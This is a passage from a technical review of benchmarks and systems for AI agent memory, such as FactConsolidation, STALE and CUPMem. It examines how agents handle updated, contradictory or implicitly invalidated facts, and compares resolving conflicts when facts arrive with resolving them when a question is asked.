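| GPT-4o | 92 | 88 | 85 | 60 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 61 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 82 | 72 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 49 | 62 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 46 | 45 | 43 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash can both hold the longest list in full, but they scored higher when given only the ten chunks that BM25 retrieved, about 2% of the list. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 36 to 51 and Gemini from 30 to 47. Many of their errors on the full list were therefore failures to use the right sentence, which was in the input. An operator who adds a correction to a long context can't be sure that the model will use it, even if nothing has been lost.

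GPT-4o's score on the longest list is hard to interpret because its context window holds only about the newest half of the list. Some questions become easier because the old value is cut and no conflict remains, while others can't be answered from the list because the new value is cut too. The score doesn't show which effect is larger.

The multi-hop scores reflect reasoning ability as much as memory. On the 6,000-token list, GPT-4o got 92% of single-hop questions right but only 28% of multi-hop questions. If it chose the right version of each fact 92% of the time and combined the facts without error, it would get about 85% of two-fact questions and 72% of four-fact questions. The whole list was in its context window, so most of the loss must come from combining the facts. It also had only ten tokens for its answer, too few to write out intermediate steps, whereas o4-mini works through a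 problem before it replies. A memory system with GPT-4o-mini as its reader would probably score badly on these questions even if its store were perfect.

### Settling conflicts as the facts arrive

The systems that did best in these tests keep both versions and choose between them when a question comes. Qin and Lu's system resolves the conflict earlier, when the new value arrives. It marks the old value as superseded and links it to the new one, so each key has one current value. The reader normally receives only the current values.

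This works only if the software recognises when two sentences are about the same key. On the 6,000-token list, the model that extracts facts created 346 entries for the 239 keys, because it sometimes gave one key several names. An update stored under a new name does not replace the value stored under the old one. To fix this, the software finds names with similar embeddings and uses a model to judge whether they mean the same thing. The model accepted 37 of 133 pairs when given only the names, but 2 of 135 when also given the values, so Qin and Lu give it only the names.

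FactConsolidation's sentences follow fixed templates, which should make keys about as easy to match as they can be. A shop's documents, by contrast, might refer to the same period as the "refund window", the "returns period" and "how long customers have to change their minds". An operator who edits a record by its identifier avoids this matching problem for that record, but not for other entries that hold the same fact under another name.

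Qin and Lu report that resolving conflicts as facts arrived gave 1.4 to 2.9 times the multi-hop accuracy of a flat store of numbered facts, when the reader was limited to a single read of the store in both cases. On single-hop questions, the share of outdated answers stayed between 3% and 7% as the history grew about fortyfold, even though the old values remained in the store.

### A test of forgetting in which nothing is forgotten

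Hu and colleagues originally called this category conflict resolution, and one of the ICLR reviewers still used that name in October 2025. The later name, selective forgetting, overstates what the test measures. Their definition includes identifying outdated information and discarding it. In their reply to the reviewers, they distinguished the task from earlier work on updating knowledge by its emphasis on "the explicit removal of non-essential information". In their comparison of benchmarks, they do not credit LongMemEval with testing selective forgetting, although it has questions about changed facts.

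However, the score depends only on the answer. GPT-5-mini got the highest score with every old fact still in its context window, and BM25, which removes nothing, did far better than Mem0. A score of 78% is therefore not evidence that an agent would honour 78% of deletion requests. Benchmarks that include instructions to forget need a different kind of question.

The reviewers also had doubts about the task. One called it "boutique, somewhat fabricated" and asked why it was worth measuring. Hu and colleagues replied that every memory has limited capacity and has to shed outdated information. That is a good reason to study forgetting, but it does not make this task a test of forgetting. Their answer to the complaint that the data is artificial was better. They said that a natural history of more than 100,000 tokens rarely comes with clear labels for which facts are out of date. The numbering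 in a list makes this clear, and anyone can mark the answers in the same way.

The example given to show why the category matters is a user who names the pear as her favourite fruit, explains two weeks later that she mistyped and actually loves peas, and later asks the agent what her favourite is. This user says that she is correcting herself, whereas in FactConsolidation the second sentence just states a different value, and only its serial number shows that it replaces the first. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, listed the artificial serial numbers among the paper's weaknesses and considered it unresolved whether the results carry over to other settings, but still recommended a weak acceptance.

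The task is easier than an operator's real situation in at least one way, because serial numbers always give the right order, while the dates in a real store may not.

Another reviewer asked what would happen under different rules for conflicts, so Hu and colleagues tested two on GPT-4.1-mini. Telling the model always to overwrite the earlier fact gave 40% on single-hop questions and 4% on multi-hop ones, compared with 36% and 5% with the normal prompt. Telling it to discard an earlier fact only if the later one explicitly negated it or marked it as incorrect gave 28% and 4%.

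Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence that prompting alone cannot solve the problem. The experiment supports that claim only weakly, though it may be true. The normal prompt already gives priority to the newest fact, so the first rule mostly repeats it, and a gain of four questions out of 100 could easily be due to chance.

The lower score under the second rule can be explained by the model sometimes following the rule literally. A sentence that names Oscar Wilde as the author does not state that Bram Stoker isn't, so a model that always followed the rule literally would keep the old value nearly every time and score close to zero. GPT-4.1-mini still gave the new value in 28 cases, so it seems to have followed the rule only some of the time. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which is that the rule overloads the model or makes it too cautious.

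The second rule is reasonable for some uses because it stops a passing remark from overwriting a policy. An operator whose agent follows this rule would have to write "the 30-day window no longer applies" as well as "refunds within 14 days".

### When the new fact is false

In each pair of contradictory facts in FactConsolidation, the newer statement is false, so it conflicts with what a language model learned in training. For example, the benchmark counts Oscar Wilde as the correct author of *Dracula* if the newer statement names him. The model may receive that statement from memory and still answer Bram Stoker.

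When the correct answer is false in the real world, the model is very unlikely to have learned it in training, so there is little need for a control version. A correct answer is strong evidence that the memory system kept the new fact, passed it to the model and used it in the reply.

A wrong answer is much harder to interpret. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to manage an agent's memory and tested it on MemoryAgentBench with Qwen3.7-Max as the reader. They warn that this reader can override the planted facts, so the single-hop score partly measures the reader. They left out the multi-hop questions because, they argue, a model can detect the counterfactuals in them, which makes the results weak evidence about the memory. They also replaced the word-for-word marking with an LLM judge, because a long answer can include the right words by accident.

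Wrong answers don't show whether an agent missed the newer statement or rejected it, because the older statement in each pair is also the true one. An agent that answers "Bram Stoker" may have retrieved line 212 and missed line 907, which is a memory failure, or it may have retrieved line 907 and rejected it in favour of what it learned in training.

How often readers reject planted facts probably varies a lot between models and set-ups. The available results give some limits:

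- On the 6,000-token list, o4-mini answered every single-hop question with the planted fact, so it did not override any of them. On a longer list it may still fall back on training when it fails to find the newer line.
- In Qin and Lu's tests, at most 7% of single-hop answers were outdated. A reader that fell back on training would usually give the outdated value, so this can't have happened often.
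- Wang and colleagues got 31% with a memory manager of 4 billion parameters and 66% with one of 8 billion, using the same reader. Qwen3.7-Max must have accepted the planted fact in about two-thirds of the questions in the second case, and the quality of the memory clearly still mattered.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results tentatively suggest the other way. It scored 46, 45 and 43 as the list grew from 32,000 to 262,000 tokens, so length was evidently not its main difficulty. GPT-4o scored 88 on the shortest of those lists. A model that often relied on its training instead of the list would produce similarly flat scores, but so might one that handled the serial numbers badly, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two.

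The confound also affects comparisons of whole systems. Without the multi-hop questions, the 100 single-hop questions make up a quarter of Wang and colleagues' overall MemoryAgentBench score. That score rose from 46.2 with the smaller memory manager to 56.7 with the larger one, and 8.75 of those 10.5 points came from FactConsolidation.

Making both statements in a pair false would separate the two kinds of error. For example, the list could first name Mary Shelley as the author of *Dracula* and later name Oscar Wilde. An agent that answers Shelley has used an outdated memory, and one that answers Stoker has relied on its training. Invented people and books would also work, since the model would have no prior knowledge of them, but then the test could not show whether the model will accept an edit that contradicts what it learned in training.

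Operators need to know about that only in some cases. A single shop's refund window is unlikely to be in a model's training data, so the model has little to use in place of the stored record, except perhaps a general idea of what shops usually allow. But some edits concern public facts that changed after the model's training, such as a new tax rate or a company's new chief executive. For the model, such an edit is much like the claim about Wilde. If it answers with the old tax rate, the customer gets the wrong price even if the memory store holds the new rate.

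## Experiments that locate where an update fails

If an agent quotes an old tax rate after the rate has been updated, the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The software may have stored the new rate badly, the search may have missed it, or the model may have received both rates and used the old one. To tell these failures apart, researchers change one step of the memory system, keep the others fixed, and check whether accuracy changes.

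Such comparisons are easy to misread because the two set-ups often differ in more than the factor being studied. In *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) changed their main conclusion after adding one control.

### Picking the newest fact

Reddy and Challaram used the single-hop questions in FactConsolidation, the numbered list of contradictory facts. For each question, a BM25 search returned ten facts, and the researchers varied how GPT-4o-mini got from those facts to an answer.

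In the simplest set-up, the model reads the ten facts and the rule that higher-numbered facts are newer, then answers directly. This set-up averaged 67.2% over four list lengths, with 100 questions at each.

Another set-up splits the work between the model and ordinary program code. The model copies out only the facts that answer the question, with their serial numbers, and does not choose between them. The code then returns the value with the largest serial number. For the question of who wrote *Dracula*, the model would list "212, Bram Stoker" and "907, Oscar Wilde", and the code would return Oscar Wilde. This set-up averaged 78.0%. It beat the direct answer by 8 points on the shortest list and 21 points on the longest.

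The first version of the paper, from May 2026, attributed the gap to the language model. It proposed that the model fell back on what it had learned in training, and that it lost track of the largest number when longer lists brought up more conflicting facts. The growing gap seemed consistent with this explanation.

The revised version added an intermediate set-up, in which the model extracts the candidates as before but a model instead of code picks the newest. Accuracy was 76.0%, whereas it should have dropped back towards 67% if models could not track which fact is newest. On the longest list, the model and the code picked the same fact in all 59 cases that had at least two candidates, so the final choice explained none of the 21-point gap there. Reddy and Challaram now say the lesson is "not that LLMs cannot track freshness". In their view, the model does better when it doesn't have to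 find the relevant facts, apply the rule and write the answer all at once.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the direct set-up also ran at a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) and produced free text instead of a structured list. Either difference could account for part of the remaining 8.8 points. Splitting the work also loses some correct answers, since 10.5% of the questions were answered correctly only by the direct set-up, compared with about 21% only by the split pipeline.

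Reddy and Challaram read about 30 of the split pipeline's wrong answers. In roughly half, the model had listed a fact about the wrong subject or misjudged whether a fact's wording matched the question. The planted fact was missing from the ten retrieved in about 10%, and real-world knowledge may have interfered in about another 10%. The sample is small, but it suggests that operators of similar pipelines should worry more about which facts the model selects as relevant than about whether it can compare dates.

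The split pipeline lost this advantage on LongMemEval. On 45 of the benchmark's questions about changed facts, with dates in place of serial numbers, the pipeline got 26 right and answering directly got 29. The two methods disagreed on only seven questions, too few to show that either is better. In five of the seven, only the pipeline was wrong. Three of those five needed a yes or no, but the pipeline gave the supporting fact instead, which was marked wrong. The other two asked for a previous status and a total over a period, so taking the latest date was the wrong rule.

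### Finding the second fact

For multi-hop questions, Reddy and Challaram split the question into parts and run the same procedure on each in turn, using the answer to one part in the search for the next. On the 262,000-token list, this scored 27% with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o. The systems in the table they compare against scored at most 7%, but GPT-5-mini, which is not in that table, scored 28%.

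Errors in choosing the current value don't fully explain these scores. GPT-4o-mini got 82% of single-hop questions right on the same list. At that rate, it would get about 45% right even on four-step questions if it made no other errors.

Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contract Memory Compiler* that the order of two operations is what matters. Suppose the shop's memory records that returns go through Courier A, that Courier A's depot is on Mill Street, and that Courier B's depot is on Dock Road. The operator then switches the shop to Courier B. When a customer asks where to drop off a parcel, the system must work out who the current courier is before it can find the record about Dock Road.

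Their system does this in two stages. Before any question arrives, a language model turns each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "shop, courier, Courier B", and records its source. The software goes through these in order and keeps the latest value for each subject and relation. When a question arrives, the software starts from the names in it, follows the current values for up to five steps, and passes the original statements it reached to the reader, which answers once.

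Song and colleagues tested whether the order matters by changing only which records the reader received, keeping the extracted facts and the reader the same. The scores are percentages over 400 single-hop and 400 multi-hop questions.

| What the reader receives | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Records found by following current values | 97.25 | 78.25 |
| Records found by following old values, then brought up to date | 97.25 | 21.50 |
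| Current facts that share the most words with the question | 97.50 | 20.75 |
| Records found by following current values, with the old values put back | 32.00 | 11.75 |

The second row is the most useful for an operator. In the courier example, this reader would receive the facts that the shop uses Courier B and that Courier A's depot is on Mill Street. Both are true and current, but the address it needs is missing. An agent can therefore send a customer to the wrong place or fail to answer, even though the edit worked and the model received no outdated value.

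Removing every outdated fact doesn't solve this either. In a related test, Song and colleagues gave a smaller reader, Qwen3.5-4B, all the current facts and none of the outdated ones. It got 95.25% of single-hop questions right but only 22.50% of multi-hop questions.

The last row also helps interpret older scores. Facts that never changed kept their value in that test, so the 32% suggests that an agent could miss every edit and still answer about three in ten single-hop questions. On the longest list, the figure was 27%. Mem0 and Zep scored even lower on that list in Hu and colleagues' tests, so they must also have failed on many unchanged facts. Qin and Lu found direct evidence of this for Zep. On the 6,000-token list, its search returned the current value for only 32 of 100 questions when a small model did the extraction. A larger extraction model raised that to 78, and Zep's accuracy rose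 from 15% to 77%.

It is uncertain how far Contract Memory Compiler's own result would carry over to a real store. The sentences in FactConsolidation are so regular that the extraction model found exactly one fact in 18,333 of 18,336 statements, and the system finds its starting point by matching names exactly. Song and colleagues also used the benchmark while developing the system, and say the result still needs independent confirmation. An automated check flagged 33 of the 800 reference answers as possibly outdated. If they are, the benchmark would mark correct replies to those questions wrong. Even if all the flagged multi-hop answers counted against the system, it would still lead the version in the second row by 50.5 points.

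They also ran Reddy and Challaram's pipeline with the same reader, HY4-preview. It scored 98.00% on single-hop and 60.75% on multi-hop questions, so a better reader closed much of the apparent gap between the two approaches. The remaining 17.5-point gap is some evidence for settling conflicts before the question is asked, but the systems also differ in how they extract facts and how often they call the model.

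Qin and Lu's system, MoM, also settles conflicts on arrival. Their most informative control is a flat store that keeps every version of every fact, along with its position in the list. On the 6,000-token list, this store got 94% of single-hop questions right, compared with 95% for MoM and 71% for the same store without positions. Recording the order was evidently enough for questions about one fact. On multi-hop questions, MoM got 41% and the ordered store 14%, but on the longest list they got 11% and 8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting the reader make up to three more lookups raised MoM's 11% to 29%, which agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that the missing piece is often the second record.

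These are the best recent scores on the 262,000-token list, with GPT-5-mini for comparison:

| System | Reported by | Reader | Conflicts settled | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Memory Compiler | Song and colleagues | HY4-preview | On arrival | 95 | 61 |
| Extraction, then code | Reddy and Challaram | GPT-4o | At the question | 93 | 41 |
| MoM with extra lookups | Qin and Lu | Qwen3-4B | On arrival | 87 | 29 |
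| Extraction, then code | Reddy and Challaram | GPT-4o-mini | At the question | 82 | 27 |
| Whole list in context | Hu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | At the question | 78 | 28 |

### Facts that change several times

Reddy and Challaram's model usually had to choose between only two candidates, because FactConsolidation usually provides no more than that. An agent in use may face more, for example when a refund policy has gone through eight versions in a few years.

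Qin and Lu tested longer sequences with objects that move around a simulated house. Each of 140 cases has one target object and four others, and all five move the same number of times. The agent then has to say where the target is. In one set-up, the software updates the object's record after every move, and the model that answers sees only the latest location. In the others, the model gets ten retrieved statements about moves, with or without numbers showing their order.

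| Moves per object | Record updated on arrival | Retrieved statements | Retrieved statements with order numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, since most real stores keep dates. A small model that could almost always pick the later of two moves gave wrong answers on more than a third of the longest sequences. The retrieved statements included the ones it needed, and when it received only the target's moves, sorted by time, it got 94.3% right at eight moves. Qin and Lu did not test a method in which a model picks out the relevant moves and code selects the latest, which might have done about as well as updating on arrival.

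The perfect scores in the second column depend on every statement naming its object in the same way, so that the software could always identify which record to change. In a separate test with a single move described indirectly in two steps, updating on arrival scored 92.9% and reading the original statement scored 96.4%.

### When the software discards the wrong fact

To help the reader, many systems remove memories they classify as outdated. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tests what happens when that classification is wrong.

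The test set, ValidityMem-530, has 530 invented questions, each with about ten memories. Every memory has a correct label, such as current, superseded or expired. Vinayaka compared giving the reader all the memories, unlabelled, with leaving out those labelled as outdated. Vinayaka then repeated the comparison with a growing share of the labels replaced by wrong ones. The memories and the reader stayed the same, so any change in the effect of leaving memories out came from the labels.

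On a subset of 204 questions, using perfect labels to choose which memories to drop raised accuracy by 18.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 23.0 points for a Claude Sonnet model. When each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, dropping memories lowered accuracy by about 18 points for all three models. Dropping memories began to help when between 67% and 76% of the labels were correct, depending on the model.

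Vinayaka warns against using those figures as thresholds. One of the paper's results supports this warning, since a simple rule-based labeller got 81% of labels right but gave GPT-4o-mini no benefit. The labeller treated an exact repetition of an earlier statement as a duplicate, so it failed when a value changed and then changed back. For example, if a shop changed its refund window from 30 days to 14 and then back to 30, the labeller would ignore the second "30 days" and keep 14 as the current figure.

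The kind of error matters more than the overall error rate. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka introduced one kind of error at a time. When 20% of the labels under test were wrong, dropping facts labelled outdated still gained 18.0 points if the errors kept outdated facts, but only 4.7 points if they removed current ones. At 40%, dropping gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second. A reader that sees both the old and current refund windows may still pick the right one, but it has little chance if the current one is missing.

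Keeping every memory and adding labels is a risky compromise. With GPT-4o-mini, it gained 15.7 points when the labels were right but lost 11.8 when they were badly wrong, because the reader followed them. Vinayaka suggests checking on a sample of real questions whether dropping memories helps, and keeping them all without labels if it doesn't. In this test, choosing this way scored 65.5% over a range of error rates, only slightly more than the 64.1% for always dropping.

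Qin and Lu found the same problem when they tested MoM, which drops the earlier of two conflicting messages, on LongMemEval. On questions about changed facts, MoM cut outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. Applying MoM to all 500 questions roughly halved accuracy on those that combine several facts, from 29.3% to 15.2%. If a user mentions one film in March and another in May, MoM can treat the second as a replacement for the first, so the agent undercounts the films she has seen.

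Vinayaka saw a similar failure on FactConsolidation's multi-hop questions. The extraction step grouped different relations together, so keeping only the newest facts removed others that were still needed, and accuracy fell from 9% to 4%. When the facts were extracted separately for each step, dropping the older ones instead raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. However, Vinayaka had tuned the extraction instructions on the same questions, and the gain on 100 new questions from a longer list was only 3 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to +8. In that test, extraction found the evidence for the answer in only 26 cases, so the decision about what to drop seldom mattered.

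### Settling a conflict on arrival or at the question

On FactConsolidation, settling conflicts as facts arrive gives the best multi-hop scores. In natural conversation, results so far favor settling them when a question is asked. Qin and Lu tested both approaches on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts. Using only MoM's stored values, they got 52.6% right and gave the outdated value in 33.3% of the cases where they could score this. Searching the original messages and dropping superseded ones at question time got 65.4% right, with 9.3% outdated.

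The stored values were worse mainly because the extraction model missed changes that users mentioned in passing. One user's figure for a home went from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning it, and the model recorded neither number. A larger extraction model recorded both numbers and raised overall accuracy to 61.5%, but it still stored many new values under new names, which left the old values in place.

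An operator who edits a record directly avoids both problems for that record. The poor results for updates made in conversation are therefore weak evidence against resolving operator edits when they arrive, but better evidence against replacing the original messages with extracted values.

The two approaches also fail differently. If the model picks the wrong refund window when a customer asks, the original records stay intact and the next customer may get the right answer. But the model has to resolve the same conflict for every question, so it may tell one customer 14 days and the next 30. If the wrong window is chosen when the information arrives, every customer who asks gets the same wrong answer until someone corrects it.

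Whether a false update can be undone depends on whether the software kept the old value. Qin and Lu tested this by stating an object's location, adding a false update, and later retracting the update without repeating the original location. In the shop example, this would mean telling the agent that last week's change to 14 days was a mistake, without saying that the window used to be 30 days. Software that had kept the old value and recorded what replaced it recovered the original location in every case, while software that had overwritten the value never did and could not have, because the location was no longer stored anywhere.

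But keeping the old value is not enough. Zep still had it in every case, marked as invalid, but never restored it because it had no operation for doing so. With a plain archive of statements, the reader worked out the original location in 97.9% of cases when the retraction came straight after the false update, and in 92.0% when 32 unrelated updates came between them.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) separates what an agent stores from what it uses. The system keeps every original message. To answer a question, a model reads the stored history, picks out the relevant facts and leaves out those that a newer value has replaced. The old values remain available for questions about the past, such as what the refund window was in May.

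On the 6,000-token multi-hop questions, this scored 74% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 51% when the system left replaced values among the facts it used. When the model had to prepare the memory without seeing the question, the score was 56%. Preparing memory in advance can still work well, since Song and colleagues' system does so and scored 90% on the same list. It keeps all the current facts and selects among them once it sees the question, whereas Li and Li's variant has to guess in advance which facts will be needed. The systems were tested with different models, so this comparison is not conclusive, but deciding early which values are current seems less risky than discarding information early.

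The systems also differ in cost. Li and Li's system rereads the history for each question, which is practical for 6,000 tokens but much less so for 262,000. Qin and Lu estimate that after about 70 questions about the same history, extracting facts on arrival costs less overall than searching the original messages each time. Some systems do part of the work between a message's arrival and a question. *MindMemOS* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, merges duplicates and resolves conflicts during idle periods, and defaults to changes that don't remove anything when the order of events is unclear. An operator who checks an edit immediately in such a system may see a record that the software has yet to revise.

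An operator can confirm an edit more easily if the system resolves conflicts when records arrive, because the operator can then check the current value before any customer asks about it. A system that waits for a question holds only the competing records until then. It can log its decisions, as Reddy and Challaram's pipeline does by saving the candidates and the serial number it chose, but the log covers only questions that someone has already asked.

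A less reliable source can still overwrite a current value in the store. Qin and Lu acknowledge that MoM does not weight statements by who made them, so a customer's claim that the refund window is 60 days could replace the operator's statement that it is 14 days.

Inspecting one record may also miss another copy of the fact. When Qin and Lu audited MoM's store after the longest FactConsolidation list, they found the current value for 99% of the facts. But for 13% of the facts that had changed, an outdated value was still active under a different name. These outdated values caused few wrong answers in the benchmark, so they were hard to detect from accuracy alone.

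## Conflicts that no message states, and conflicts with no single answer

Suppose the shop's memory contains a record that customers can return goods at the Park Street counter. On 1 July the operator adds a record that the lease on Park Street has ended. Because one record is about returns and the other is about a lease, software that looks for two values of the same fact will miss the conflict and keep both. The agent may then go on sending customers to a closed counter.

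*STALE* tests conflicts that no message states. It has 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier memory, with three questions about each. LongMemEval and FactConsolidation do not test such conflicts, because their old and new statements answer the same question.

### What counts as an unstated conflict

In each scenario, the later message must make something the agent learned earlier untrue, given ordinary knowledge of the world. No message may state the change explicitly, as "I no longer cycle" or "actually, I now take the bus" would.

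In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute of the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks her leg. Her message is about her health, and the agent has to infer that it casts doubt on a memory about her commute. The Park Street lease is a conflict of this second kind.

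Language models wrote the scenarios from a list of 104 attributes. One model wrote the earlier message, another wrote a later message that was meant to undermine the first without mentioning it, and a third step rejected pairs that gave the conflict away. At least one member of the research team then reviewed each pair. Models worked the two messages into chats, which went into a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. The other chats came from LongMemEval, filtered to remove any that might give further clues about the change.

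### Three questions about a broken leg

In the paper's own example, a user says that she loves her daily 10-mile bike ride to the office. Later she complains that her doctor wants her leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks. The agent then gets three questions, each in a separate call:

1. **About the old state.** Does the user still commute by bike? The agent should recognise that she probably doesn't.
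2. **Presupposing the old state.** Since the user enjoys her bike commute, can the agent recommend a scenic route for tomorrow? The agent should question the assumption or bring up the injury.
3. **A task that depends on the new state.** The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there. She mentions neither the bike nor the leg, and the agent should suggest something like a taxi.

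The third question comes closest to checking an agent's actions, although the agent only writes a recommendation and doesn't book anything.

An LLM judge marks the answers, and people who checked 240 of its decisions agreed with 95.8% of them. The judge accepted only 2 of the 133 answers that people considered wrong. On task questions, it rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people considered right, so the task scores are probably a little too low.

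### Most systems accept an outdated assumption

These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the systems tested. In each group of three, the first figure is for questions about the old state, the second for questions that presuppose it, and the third for tasks.

| System | Same attribute | Change that spreads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMem | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |
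| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 1 / 22 | 3.5 / 0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10 / 0 / 19 | 3 / 1 / 3 | 6.0 |

The newest language models tested here date from February and March 2026, and later ones may do much better. Even among these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.4 when both had the whole history in their context windows.

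Four of the five existing memory frameworks scored below 10%. All five used GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% on its own. That comparison is slightly unfair to the frameworks. The full history didn't fit into GPT-4o-mini's context window, so the researchers removed irrelevant chats and kept the two that mattered.

Nearly every system did worst on questions that presuppose the old state. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but when the question had an outdated premise, it noticed the problem in only 30% of cases.

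One possible reason is that the question is itself the newest statement about the user. If someone writes "since the user lives in Seattle", an agent that always trusts the latest statement has reason to believe it, because people do move back. STALE always counts this as a mistake. That is the right scoring for an operator, because a customer who asks "Since you take returns at Park Street, are you open on Sunday?" should not be able to convince the agent that a closed returns counter is open again. Customers often ask questions like this, so an operator who tests an edit only with neutral questions will miss a common failure.

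### The agent finds the new evidence and ignores it

LightMem scored highest among the existing frameworks, so the researchers traced its errors. On the first two kinds of question, its search returned the new evidence among the top 20 results in 77.5% of cases. When it did, LightMem still gave wrong answers to 56.1% of the questions that asked about the old state and 99.0% of those that presupposed it. On tasks, the search found the new evidence in 67.8% of cases, and 78.6% of the answers in those cases were wrong.

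Ranking accounts for some of this. The old memory came first in the results for 88.2% of direct questions, and the new one for only 5.2%. A similarity search is likely to produce this result, since a question about cycling resembles a memory about cycling more than it resembles one about a leg cast. But on tasks, which don't mention the old state, the old memory came first only 25.5% of the time and most answers still failed, so better ranking alone would probably not fix the problem.

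LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, since a new message triggers a search for related memories that may need updating. The old memory was among the top three candidates in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem selected only 3.3% of those old memories for an update. The rest stayed in the store beside the new evidence, with nothing to show which of the two applied.

In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle later mentioned settling into a new place in Austin. When asked directly, the agent said that the user had moved to Austin. But when a request for neighbourhood resources assumed that the user lived in Seattle, the agent gave advice about Seattle. For that request, the old memory ranked first and the best memory about Austin ranked tenth. An operator who tested the update with only the direct question would have concluded that it had worked.

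The researchers also measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models that read the whole history without a memory system. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it processes another part. While reading the new chat, the models gave little attention to the old one, so there was little sign that they connected the two before the question came. On tasks, correct answers tended to coincide with more attention to the new chat relative to the old. This is a correlation in small samples of up to 20 scenarios per group, so it doesn't show that the attention caused the correct answers.

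### CUPMem decides when the message arrives

CUPMem, a prototype memory system by the same researchers, sorts memories into labelled slots, such as the user's health or current way of commuting. When the user mentions a broken leg, CUPMem first updates the health slot. A language model then predicts which other slots the change might affect, in this case transport, and CUPMem also runs a limited search for anything outside those slots.

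For each old memory that this turns up, a model decides whether to keep it, retire it, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The last option is for cases like a broken leg, which suggests that the user isn't cycling to work but not how she gets there instead. Retired memories stay in an archive. When a question arrives, the software compares the question's assumptions with these labels, and the reader answers from the memories that are still active.

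CUPMem scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% on its own. CUPMem's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes entirely from the questions that presuppose the old state. On the other two kinds, Gemini averages about 72% and CUPMem about 64%. CUPMem was weakest on tasks, scoring 32% and 43%, although it recognised about 90% of the changes when asked directly. An operator who cares about what the agent does should give more weight to the task scores than to the overall score.

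The benchmark's own designers built CUPMem, so its score is weaker evidence than an outside team's result would be. They sensibly fixed the slots before the evaluation, without using the benchmark's scenarios or labels. But they knew what STALE tests, and CUPMem has a dedicated step for each of STALE's two main difficulties, changes that spread and questions with outdated assumptions. The slots also describe a person's everyday life, as the benchmark does. A shop would need different slots, including some way to link its premises to its returns policy. CUPMem costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

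A more serious limitation is that every scenario in STALE contains a change. The correct answer to a question such as "Does the user still commute by bike?" is always some form of no, and the judge accepts any answer that recognises the old information as possibly out of date. An agent that treated everything it remembered as possibly out of date would therefore get full marks on these questions, though it would be very frustrating to use.

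To detect this, the benchmark would need control scenarios in which the later remark leaves the old memory valid, such as one where a user breaks a finger but still takes the train. Without them, CUPMem's score doesn't show how many valid memories it retires by mistake. In Vinayaka's tests, removing current facts did more harm than keeping outdated ones.

### A scorpion in a boot

STALE's definition requires the new message to rule out the old memory, but not all of its scenarios clearly meet this requirement. In its example of a change that spreads, a user has become accustomed to the pace of life in Portland. Later, the user mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The paper treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland.

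Bark scorpions live in the deserts of the American Southwest, so a move is a reasonable guess. But the user might be on holiday, working away for a month or staying with a sister in Phoenix. The remark makes it less likely that the user still lives in Portland, but doesn't rule it out. An agent that replaced the home address on this evidence could send the next parcel to the wrong state.

The sensible response is to ask where the user is living. STALE's marking allows for this on direct questions, because an answer that only raises doubts about Portland would pass. Marking is stricter on task questions, where the judge has to fail replies that are too generic or vague, so an agent that asks first might be marked wrong.

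The reviewers had instructions to reject scenarios that relied on a loose association or whose new message was too weak. The paper's scorpion example suggests that they applied this rule leniently. The paper doesn't report how often independent readers agree that an old memory has become invalid, so the number of doubtful scenarios is unknown. On direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% for same-attribute changes and 69% for changes that spread, and some of that difference may be justified caution.

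The broken leg raises a different problem because it invalidates the old memory only temporarily. The researchers dated each question to a time when the new state still held. An agent could therefore delete the cycling memory and still pass the test, but it would have no record of the user's usual commute once the cast came off. Similarly, if Park Street were closed for two weeks of repairs, the shop would want its agent to stop mentioning the counter but keep it in memory.

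### Later statements that should not replace earlier ones

In STALE, the later message always prevails. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, also test cases in which it shouldn't. They simulated chat histories for 12 users, with an average of 52 sessions, 204,000 tokens and 124 questions per user. The questions cover three kinds of conflict:

- In a dynamic conflict, something has really changed, such as the user's job, and the newest statement is right.
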